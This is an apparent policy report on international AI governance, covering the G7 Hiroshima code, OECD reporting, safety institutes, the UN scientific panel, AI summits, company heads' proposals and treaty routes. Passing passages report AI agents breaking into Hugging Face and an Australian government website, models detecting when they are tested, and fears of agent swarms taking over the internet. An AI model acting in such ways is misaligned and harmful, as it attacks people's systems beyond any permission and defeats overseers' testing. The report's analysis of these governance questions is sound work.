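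The threat was also not tied to any common safety rule. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* finds that the administration defines "American AI" by its chips and models, no longer by partners' commitments. A foreign government cannot earn access by adopting safety rules if the United States grants access for other reasons.

Using access to large markets as a lever would give more countries a say. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members open their combined markets only to AI companies that accept pre-release testing and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). This is the only one of the four levers that could also put pressure on American laboratories. Its weakness is that any government in the group could drop the conditions to get a new model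 sooner.

### Whether access could move China

China has joined this kind of club before. It became a full member of the FATF in 2007 and has since let foreign experts grade its laws and enforcement. Membership gave it a say in setting the standard, and the FATF's approval was useful to Chinese banks, which were expanding abroad.

Neither condition currently holds for AI. China already does without the best American chips, so a threat to withhold them adds little, and it would have no seat in a US-led forum unless the founders offered one. The American-led AI framework is widely seen in China as an exclusive system of rules and alliances, according to an article in China-US Focus. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) reported that the United States and eight partners agreed in November 2026 to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks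 involving China. That agreement is unlikely to weaken the perception. A column in Jewish World Review describes the task as persuading Chinese officials that AI safety "is not another name for holding China back".

In *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander propose keeping export controls and access to American models out of the safety talks. That would protect the talks from the chip dispute, but it would give up the main rewards Washington could offer. A compromise would leave existing controls unchanged and offer something new and reversible, such as rented computing power for safety research that both sides could monitor.

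In 1987 the United States and Britain, both willing to agree, put joint pressure on Japan, whose banks needed their markets. This precedent is less helpful with China than it first seems, because it does not show how one member of a pair can force the other to agree. If the United States and China did agree on AI rules, their combined share of the world's computing capacity would give them more power over other countries than the United States and Britain had over Japan. Those countries would then have good reason to ask for a seat while the terms were still open, as Japan got in Basel.

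## The G7 and the OECD: rules agreed without China

In June 2019 China accepted a set of AI principles that the OECD had written without it. This is the best evidence that China may later accept rules made by a group of mostly rich democracies. The G7's code of conduct for AI developers, and the public reports that companies make under it, are more demanding than the principles and have not been taken up in China. Since the spring of 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies have urged Washington to lead a stronger arrangement, but they disagree about when China should join.

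### The OECD principles and the G20

About fifty experts prepared the principles over a few months. The OECD's 36 members and six other countries, including Brazil and Argentina, adopted them on 22 May 2019. Under the principles, AI should benefit people and the planet and respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. People should be able to understand and challenge its results. Systems should be secure and safe, and somebody should be accountable for them. The OECD added five recommendations to governments, such as funding research and preparing workers, but neither these nor the principles are binding.

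Japan held the G20 presidency that year, and on 9 June G20 ministers meeting in Tsukuba attached the OECD's text to their statement almost word for word. The leaders welcomed the principles in Osaka at the end of the month. The ministers supported the five principles but only took note of the recommendations to governments. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia thus endorsed a text that mentions democratic values.

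Accepting the principles required very little of governments, since the principles set no test that a government could fail. China also did so in a forum where it was a member and Japan was the chair, and nobody asked it to join the OECD's process.

The endorsement did not extend to later versions. In May 2024 the OECD revised its principles to take account of general-purpose models, adding that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. China had no vote on that change, and the G20 text still has the 2019 wording. The principles have had more effect where legislators borrowed from them. The EU's AI Act, for instance, closely follows the OECD's definition of an AI system.

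### The Hiroshima code and its reports

G7 leaders began work on rules for advanced AI at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. They agreed there that technical standards should reflect "shared democratic values", according to Global Government Forum's *G7 leaders ‘take stock’ of AI amid calls for shared governance standards*. On 30 October they published a voluntary code of conduct with eleven actions for developers of the most advanced systems. Under the code, they should test for risks before and after release, protect their models from theft, report serious incidents and publish what their systems can and cannot do. In May 2024 Japan launched a group of governments that support the Hiroshima process. The group began with 49 countries and regions and does not include China.

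The code had no means of showing whether anyone followed it until February 2025, when the OECD opened a reporting system. A company answers a questionnaire in seven parts:

- how it identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages those risks and secures its systems
- what it tells the public about its models
- how it governs itself and handles incidents
- how it labels content made by AI
- what safety research it supports
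- how it tries to serve wider human interests

The OECD publishes the answers online. The first 20 reports appeared in April 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce each submitted one, as did many Japanese companies, including Fujitsu, NEC and NTT. None of the 20 came from Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

Nobody checks whether the answers are true. The OECD's September 2025 study of the first 20 reports therefore describes what companies chose to disclose. It found that developers used a mixture of technical tests and deliberate attacks on their own systems. Large technology companies tended to have more elaborate methods than the rest, and many organisations were at an early stage with tools for marking AI-made content. The questions are also open-ended, so a company can report "adversarial testing" whether its own staff spent a few days on it or outsiders spent months.

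ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper for the group of think tanks that advises the G7, proposed adding peer review and common risk indicators that would let readers compare companies. Peer review would bring the system closer to the Financial Action Task Force, whose members send experts to inspect and grade one another. Participants in a policy dialogue summarised by Kyosovska, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) called disclosure the foundation of effective voluntary frameworks. The task force's experience suggests that disclosure is most effective when someone grades the answers and a bad grade has consequences.

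Political interest in the code has faded. The leaders' next statement devoted to AI, G7 (2025), was about prosperity and adoption. In May 2026 the G7 updated the reporting framework alongside a meeting of digital ministers. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the leaders' texts a month later did not mention the process.

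### A network of government testers

China took part when governments first met to discuss the dangers of frontier models. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in Britain in November 2023, along with the United States, the EU and more than two dozen other countries. Britain and the United States then set up institutes to test advanced models. Other governments followed, and an international network of these institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

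The network's most practical work is joint testing. Several institutes run the same tests on the same model and compare results, which shows where differences in method or in the language of the questions change the outcome. Governments will need this before they can accept each other's tests, because a shared rule on testing before release means little if a Japanese institute clears a model that a British one would fail.

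In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the United States had dropped "safety" from its own. The new name is a fair description of the network's work, and it made membership easier for the Trump administration, which disliked talk of AI safety.

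China has never belonged to the network. In February 2025, several Chinese universities and institutes presented a joint counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, but it is not a member. Western institutes can test the many Chinese models that anyone can download, and the American centre published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models that autumn. Such evaluations are useful to buyers but do little to persuade China to accept the institutes' methods.

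### Évian, June 2026

The United States ordered restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models three days before the G7 met at Évian-les-Bains in France. Anthropic responded by shutting down two of those models worldwide without notice, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" at losing access.

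On 17 June the leaders had lunch with about a dozen technology executives. According to Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), company heads had joined a formal session of a G7 summit only once before, when internet companies took part in 2011. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the leaders behind closed doors, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," Axios reported in *New global order* (2026).

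Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked for a US-led coalition to shape international rules, while Altman wanted a forum for testing models. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead, but nobody made a binding commitment, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Quartz (2026) reported that Amodei's priorities included coordinated limits on chip exports to China. Trump and three members of his cabinet also discussed an American-led effort to coordinate standards, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Five months later Trump told APEC that he opposed global regulation, so he may have meant standards that Washington would set and other countries would adopt.

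The written result was modest. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier models. In it, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and risks further, and asked a group of cybersecurity experts to share information and good practice. Bitter quotes a broader pledge to impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing models, but that pledge does not appear in the growth statement. Neither the paragraph nor the pledge sets a deadline or specifies what tests a model would have to pass.

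The argument over access had more immediate consequences than either text. It gave the other six G7 members reasons both to want American cooperation and to spend heavily on alternatives, and Bitter found that they were doing both at once.

### The companies' proposals

OpenAI has favoured including China early. On 13 May 2026, hours before Trump met Xi in Beijing, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a US-led global governance body with China as a member, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). The US-led forum that Altman proposed in July would set standards, analyse models' capabilities and risks, and share AI with those who follow its rules. He thought it could also restrain the laboratories themselves. SiliconANGLE noted that he left open how its rules would be enforced. The plan as SiliconANGLE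 describes it does not exclude China, but a Chinese company would have to follow rules made under American leadership to obtain American products.

According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Hassabis published his own plan on 14 July for a US-led standards body modelled on American brokers' self-regulatory body. He had said at Évian that the body should work closely with "the international democratic community".

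Amodei set out the fullest version in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He proposed a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, defend each other against hostile AI and refuse to use AI for repression. The benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out would grow steadily until less like-minded countries were ready to meet the standards. Ideally, the whole world would join. This is close to Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's strategy of starting with the keenest members.

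Three months later, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can verify whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
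2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Governments would have to help, because competition law makes some of these agreements difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as possible and with attention to verification.

Amodei wrote that the steps need not follow strictly in that order, and he divided the last step into levels. The Indian Express reported that he would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A "speed limit" on AI systems that improve their own successors could come later. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes the final level as a full pause, which Amodei thought unlikely because it would be so hard to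 verify.

In November, Amodei (2026) described the third step more plainly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, as American coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also praised the planned incident channel. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Altman had promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his AI forecasts, would reverse the order. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, his plan begins with a verified US–China deal that prohibits very rapid progress through automated research and requires frontier training centres to publish what they do. He would also let companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, whereas Amodei wants the American lead to grow.

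| Proposal | Who agrees first | China's place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | A US-led body with broad membership | A member |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Democracies | Outside, and denied chips, unless it meets the coalition's standards |
| Altman, July 2026 | Whoever accepts the US-led forum's rules | Possible, on American terms |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Companies, then democracies | Narrow agreements, while export controls continue |
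| Kokotajlo | The United States and China | Co-founder |

### Who gains from each order

The companies would all benefit from some of their own proposals. A developer that sells worldwide would rather meet one standard than many, and Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) treats that as the executives' main business interest at Évian. (Brookings discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors.) If a forum rewarded good behaviour with access to frontier models, the reward would be the companies' own products. Limits on chip exports handicap their Chinese competitors.

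Anthropic has a particular interest in the timing. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company leads the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreement that slowed all developers equally would preserve its lead.

These interests don't show that the proposals are wrong, and some of the proposals would also burden the companies themselves. Amodei wants mandatory tests by third parties and a government power to block a model's release, and outside evaluators can report things that Anthropic would rather keep quiet. A government deciding how far to trust the plan should consider who bears the burden of each part. Anthropic bears much of the burden of inspection and testing, while export controls burden Chinese laboratories and chip sellers. Brookings would accept the companies' offer if governments and civil society help write the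 standards and somebody enforces them.

### Democracies first, or the United States and China first

The main argument for beginning with democracies is leverage. Anthropic argues that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if the United States defends its lead in computing power. Fist, Khan and colleagues also want a longer lead, partly for use in negotiations (*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*). A government that expects to stay behind has more reason to accept mutual limits than one that expects to overtake its rival.

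A New Indian Express column describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between a leader and a laggard. In one of the model's four situations, the leader would pause but the laggard would use the pause to catch up. The columnist thinks Amodei assumes this situation. According to the column, this situation ends in the model when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, but taking away the laggard's chips does not end it.

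A simplified calculation shows how export controls and evidence of danger might combine. Suppose a laggard values winning at 100, a catastrophe at −100 and joining a pause at 0. If it sees a 30 per cent chance of winning by racing on and a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe, racing is worth 30 − 10 = 20. Export controls that halve its chance of winning reduce this to 15 − 10 = 5, so it still races. Without the controls, evidence that raises its estimate of the danger to 25 per cent also leaves racing worth 5. With both, racing is worth 15 − 25 = −10, and the laggard would rather pause. On these numbers, a democratic coalition needs to show Beijing its evidence of danger as well as withhold chips. The column criticises Amodei for spending three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data.

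A bigger lead could also frighten China into racing harder. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how Beijing would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, and supporters of the leverage argument have no good answer yet. In the sum above, fear of losing would raise the value the laggard places on winning. If that value were 200, with both pressures in place, racing would be worth 30 − 25 = 5, so the laggard would keep racing.

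The G7 and the OECD have produced texts faster than the US and China have. The Hiroshima code took five months, although the first company reports came nearly two years after the work began. Three years of US–China talks have yet to produce a working incident channel. Timing is also a problem for Amodei's plan. In September he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet. According to The Indian Express, he thought that widening the American lead over three to five years would make room for limits with China. If both estimates are right, the danger will come years before the best time to negotiate. He could avoid this by seeking the narrow agreements now, as his remark about the order allows, but he would have less leverage than he wants.

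Democracies may also find their own step difficult. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within days of the September essay, The New Indian Express reported, and a G7 limit on frontier development would mean little without the United States, where most of that development happens. The part of Amodei's coalition that Washington has begun to build concerns supplies. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, according to Tanner and colleagues, and its summit statement favoured growth. The initiative controls some of the rewards that a safety agreement would need, but it does not make them conditional on safety.

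Both sequences are weak on legitimacy. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues that a pathogen designed with AI would threaten people whatever their government's alignment, so a closed coalition would not see some of the places where risk arises. He also notes that Amodei's June essay mentions developing countries only as recipients of benefits. A US–China deal would include the second major developer but leave nearly everybody else out of the drafting, a worry that Kumari (2026) raises from New Delhi in *AI slow down*. Ryan's model of broad participation is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but two rivals wrote its first draft, so the precedent supports including China early at least as much as it supports including everyone.

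If democracies agree on rules first, the most likely failure is that China will refuse rules it had no part in writing. The G20's experience in 2019 shows that China will sometimes accept such rules when they are vague and place no burden on it, but an agreement to slow development would be specific and demanding. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, doubts that Beijing will negotiate after Amodei has called it authoritarian and a grave danger. China also has an alternative in its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish in July 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues.

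The risk is smaller for technical subjects, such as how to test whether a model helps with biological weapons. China has its own reasons to want good testing methods, and a draft is easy to change. Before its members settle on a standard, the institutes' network could invite Chinese testers to a joint exercise on models that anyone can download, which would expose no company's secrets. The risk is greater for a rule on the pace of development. If democracies agreed on a number among themselves and then presented it to Beijing, Chinese officials would reasonably ask why it favored the countries in the lead.

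## The United Nations: every state at the table

All 193 members of the United Nations can speak and vote in its General Assembly, so no government there has to accept AI rules written without it. In 2024 the United States and China each led a resolution on AI in the Assembly, and each co-sponsored the other's. China still backs the UN's work on AI, but the United States has since voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel.

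### The paired resolutions of 2024

The Assembly adopted the American text without a vote on 21 March 2024. China was one of the 123 co-sponsors, according to SecurityWeek's *UN Adopts Resolution Backing Efforts to Ensure Artificial Intelligence is Safe*. Governments agreed to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. They also agreed to protect human rights at every stage from a system's design to its use, according to Mishra's (2024) *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. They encouraged help for developing countries and encouraged developers to test for risks and label AI-made content. They called on states to stop using systems that could not comply with human rights law.

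The Chinese text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), adopted on 1 July, is mainly about that help. It encourages training, joint laboratories and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms". One paragraph calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, which China could cite against American chip controls. But the United States accepted no duty to sell anything, because both sides must agree to the terms of any transfer. Bloomberg (2024) reported that Washington co-sponsored the resolution and described it as largely symbolic.

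The United States and China each won the General Assembly's support for their own theme and conceded little on the other's theme. The Chinese text reaffirms the American one. Both leave out military AI, limits on training and the danger of developers losing control of a system, and neither creates an institution or requires incident reporting. The Chinese text supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in development cooperation, which is much less than the central role in AI governance that China now wants the UN to have.

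### The panel and the yearly dialogue

In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology in which governments promised to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on how to govern AI. Negotiating the details took most of another year. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) commented on a first draft dated 19 March 2025. The Assembly adopted the final resolution that August, again without a vote.

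The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No country can have more than two. Its reports are meant to be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do. The panel is not allowed to study military AI.

In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. China and most American allies voted in favour. The panel includes two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, as well as Haitao Song and Jian Wang from China.

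The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). It concluded that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that leading models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The panel also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it. It catalogued dozens of ethical codes, laws and other governance measures, but found little evidence of how well they work.

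These are strong conclusions for a group this diverse. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), the panel included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus. Members did not have to endorse every point, though, and the preliminary report covers subjects from farming to child safety, which leaves limited room for any one danger. The panel plans shorter briefs on urgent subjects. The possible topics it has named include the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance measures. It has not named loss of control, although it warned that poor risk management could lead to catastrophe.

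The ban on military subjects matters for bringing US–China principles into the UN, because human control of nuclear weapons is the AI principle on which the two governments have come closest to agreement. The panel cannot assess whether either country is keeping that pledge, or how software might weaken it. It has also put military uses of AI in chemistry and biology outside its mandate.

The report was meant to give governments a common starting point for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The dialogue is for exchanging views, which its co-chairs summarise, and it has no power to adopt rules. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, a second dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, and the panel will write its next annual report for it.

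### The AI summits

A series of summits outside the UN has also brought the United States and China together, though the host decides whom to invite. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration there warning that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The two powers have not both signed a later summit text with the same emphasis on danger.

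| Summit | Main government text | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement on severe risks and thresholds | Signed | Attended but did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Declined | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on spreading AI's benefits | Signed | Signed |

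In Seoul, ministers agreed to identify when a model's risks would become unacceptable without further safeguards. China did not join the agreement, but one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined 15 other companies in promising to publish safety policies for their most advanced models. In Paris, about 60 signatories endorsed a statement on access, sustainability and work. Britain and the United States declined to sign. Britain said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech there.

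Nearly 90 countries and organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration, whose voluntary aims require little of those who endorsed it. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States will evidently still sign a broad text if it is voluntary and creates no authority over American companies.

The summits have no permanent secretariat, and each host chooses its own theme. Britain chose safety, France put more weight on investment and public benefit, and India on development. This flexibility helps attract governments, but nobody has the job of checking whether they kept their promises from the last summit.

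### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, none of them in the G7, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Besides China, the founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and a dozen Asian countries, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026).

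The organisation will have its headquarters in Shanghai. It aims to promote cooperation on AI and make the technology "beneficial, safe and fair", according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. These aims could cover anything from training courses to technical standards. Xinhua mentions no power to inspect laboratories or bind members. Signing the founding agreement does not necessarily bring it into force, since governments must ratify many such agreements first.

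The organisation is not part of the UN, though its members promise to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and spoke at the conference that followed. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi announced in 2023. His presence gave the organisation some standing but no legal connection to the UN. It could ask the General Assembly for observer status, which requires a resolution, or negotiate a formal relationship with the UN, as the specialised agencies have done.

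The organisation gives China some of what the G7 gives the United States, a group in which to prepare positions with friendly governments before taking them to a wider forum. It also appeals to countries that want help using AI more than limits on frontier models. Xi described it as an answer to the call of the "Global South". If the organisation develops common standards while the G7 and its partners develop others, the UN might later have to reconcile two finished sets of rules, which would be harder than drafting one.

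### The Security Council, September 2026

On 23 September 2026, the day before Xi and Trump met at the White House, France convened a Security Council session on AI. The Council had discussed AI several times since 2023, but this time the heads of leading AI companies argued for international rules in person.

According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), Amodei asked governments to ban AI help with biological weapons, agree on how to test models, improve verification and create an international system for reporting serious incidents. Apart from the ban, these requests concern how governments would learn what a model can do or has done. Altman told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. He emphasized governments accountable to their people more than specific rules.

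Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said his company used a Chinese model to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, because comparable American tools had more restrictions (The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). His account complicates any common rule on cyberattacks, because restrictions that stop a model from helping attackers may also stop it from helping their victims. A rule would have to give defenders a way to get help quickly.

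Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, disputed the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race. He said the race results from choices, including the companies' own, and urged governments to establish binding international frameworks, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He is partly right, since a company can decide how fast to develop its models and a government can regulate that company. But neither can decide for its competitors, which is why he also wanted an agreement.

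The governments took familiar positions. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. Kratsios wanted bodies like the Council to help countries build expertise at home by sharing good practice. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. Britain promised to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, which would take the subject to a forum that includes both the United States and China. Press accounts of the session report speeches but no resolution.

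Kratsios's position leaves some common ground with China. The main purpose of China's 2024 resolution is to help governments build expertise, and the UN panel found that most countries need this help. A training programme in testing models would fit what both governments have said they want, though they would probably disagree about who should run it and whose tests it should teach.

### The argument for starting with everyone

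Frontier models can harm countries that have none of their own. As the Council met, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and read files that were not public. The planned US–China incident channel does not include Australia. If the agent had been Chinese and China had warned the United States, neither government would have had a duty to tell Australia. A reporting system that covered more countries would protect more victims, and governments would have more reason to support rules that benefited them.

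Legitimacy also has practical value. Companies train frontier models in a few countries but sell them almost everywhere, and data centres, stolen copies and criminal users can be anywhere. Enforcing an agreement against misuse therefore requires help from police, customs officers and regulators in countries that did not build the model. A government that took part in drafting the rules may find it easier to justify that help at home. Guterres said more broadly in Shanghai that no "handful of countries" or companies should govern the technology, and that every nation needs a seat at the table.

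But a seat does not guarantee influence, because a delegation that cannot assess a frontier model has to rely on what the developer or a larger government tells it. This is a good reason to fund training and independent testing before asking nearly two hundred governments to vote on technical limits.

A UN panel could also give Washington and Beijing findings that neither had written. Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued from the experience of climate change that a shared scientific picture is an important first step towards collective action. If an American official cited an American laboratory's evaluation, Chinese officials might suspect a commercial or strategic motive. A finding that Kumar, Palmer, Song and Wang had all accepted would be harder to dismiss. Such a finding would not settle what either government should do, and because the United States voted against the panel, the White House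 is less likely to cite its work.

An earlier scientific effort avoided part of this problem by starting smaller, with about thirty governments. At Bletchley, they supported a report on the safety of advanced AI, which Bengio also leads. The report concentrates on risk, whereas the UN panel covers much more. The panel already cites the report and could use it for technical detail while giving more countries a part in the assessment.

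### The argument against

The UN's slowness is a serious weakness. The Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington, argues that many of the UN's procedures date from the age of telegrams and cannot keep up with AI. For example, governments promised the panel in September 2024, chose its members 17 months later and expect its next annual report in May 2027, 32 months after the promise.

The panel's own report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At those rates, over 32 months,

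slower growth: 2^(32/7) ≈ 24 times as long

faster growth: 2^(32/4) = 256 times as long

So if AI systems could complete one-hour tasks when governments made the promise, and the trend continued, they could complete tasks of at least 24 hours by the time of the report. The calculation covers only one kind of task, and other abilities may grow at a different pace, but it shows why a panel that publishes once a year needs its shorter briefs. The first report already lagged in this way, since it used the 2025 estimate of the American and Chinese shares of computing power.

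A text that everyone must accept is also likely to be weak. The Assembly can vote, so one reluctant country cannot block a resolution, but sponsors prefer to avoid a vote because a text without recorded opponents carries more political weight. They therefore remove whatever an important government will not accept. This helps explain why the 2024 resolutions passed so easily and contain so few demands.

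American refusal is the most immediate obstacle. A majority of the Assembly can create a panel over American objections, as it did in practice in February 2026, but it cannot make an American company open its models to the panel. Kevin Werbach, writing for Perry World House, expected the US government's dismissal of global governance to increase China's influence within international organisations, while possibly making those organisations less influential.

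These objections are strongest against using the UN to negotiate limits on frontier development now. They are weaker against collecting evidence or training officials, which other governments can start while the United States stays out. This work could also make a later US–China text easier to use, because more countries would have people able to judge it.

### How a US–China text could enter the UN

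Washington and Beijing could bring an agreement to the UN in several ways, each with different legal requirements. A document that is easy to adopt usually gives the UN little authority over what states do.

| Route | What adoption requires | Legal effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General Assembly resolution | A majority of those voting, or two-thirds on important questions such as peace and security | Generally a recommendation |
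| Security Council resolution | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | Can bind every UN member |
| Framework convention and protocols | An agreed text, then the number of ratifications it specifies | Binds only states that join each instrument |
| New body inside the UN | An Assembly resolution and funding | The body can study and advise but has no automatic right to inspect |
| Independent agency | A founding treaty | Members accept the powers set out in the treaty |

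A joint Assembly resolution would be the easiest route to arrange. The two governments could submit a short text that welcomed their incident channel and invited every country to name an office to receive warnings. Neither legislature would have to ratify it, and both governments have recent experience with this route, from 2024. However, other members could propose amendments, which the sponsors would have to accept or risk a vote. The Trump administration would also have to be satisfied that the text did not create a global regulator.

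The Security Council can act faster and impose duties on countries that had no part in the drafting. In April 2004, after months of talks among its five permanent members, it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which required every state to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council could require similar laws against using AI to build such weapons, but to do so under the same chapter of the Charter, it would first have to identify a threat to international peace. The United States and China could each veto any new duty, and smaller states would again have reason to object that a few governments were legislating for the world.

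A framework convention would rest on each member's consent. Its first text would set out general duties and a way to make decisions, and later protocols would add specific rules. Governments took this approach to protecting the ozone layer, agreeing on a general convention in 1985 and on the first limits on ozone-depleting chemicals in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. A US–China text could serve as the first draft of the convention, or as a model for a protocol on incidents or biological weapons. States could join the convention without accepting every protocol, which would attract more members but leave some of them outside the strictest rules.

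Under the usual rules of treaty law, an international conference adopts a text by two-thirds of the states voting, unless it chooses a different rule. The treaty binds a state only after the state consents, usually by ratifying it, and the treaty meets its own conditions for entering into force. In the United States, formal ratification normally needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. In China, the standing committee of the national legislature approves the ratification of important treaties.

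The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, shows how long this can take. According to The Independent's *What is the High Seas Treaty?*, negotiations lasted nearly two decades. It then needed 60 ratifications and took effect 120 days after the sixtieth, in January 2026. By then 83 countries had ratified it, including China. The United States had signed but not ratified, so it could attend meetings as an observer but not vote. A framework convention on AI could likewise enter into force without the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing capacity.

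A new agency could be a body inside the UN or an independent організation such as the IAEA. The Assembly can create a UN body by resolution, as it did with the scientific panel, but such a body depends on governments and companies to cooperate. An independent agency needs its own treaty. If its founders wanted it to become a UN specialised agency, they would also have to negotiate an agreement with the UN's Economic and Social Council and have the Assembly approve it. In 2024 the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI considered a new international agency but did not recommend one at that stage.

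Washington and Beijing could also begin with a bilateral treaty and let other countries join it. The UN Charter requires members to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, which publishes them, but registration gives the UN no role in running them. The two governments would have to write an accession clause specifying who could join, whether newcomers could vote on amendments and what information they would receive.

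## Checking compliance across borders

A state that joins an AI agreement will want to know whether the others are keeping it, and how hard that is to check depends on what they have promised. By November 2026 the United States and China had promised very little, so they had almost nothing to check. A cap on training would be much harder to check, because each government would need evidence about chips, software and unreleased models inside its rival's most valuable companies. Researchers have proposed ways to collect much of that evidence, but there is no public record of rival states using them on each other's AI laboratories.

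### What each stage requires

A promise to keep AI under human control gives no way to check whether a country is complying. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the steps agreed in September have no verification or enforcement, and treats them as confidence-building measures. With such measures, each side mainly needs to see whether the other takes part.

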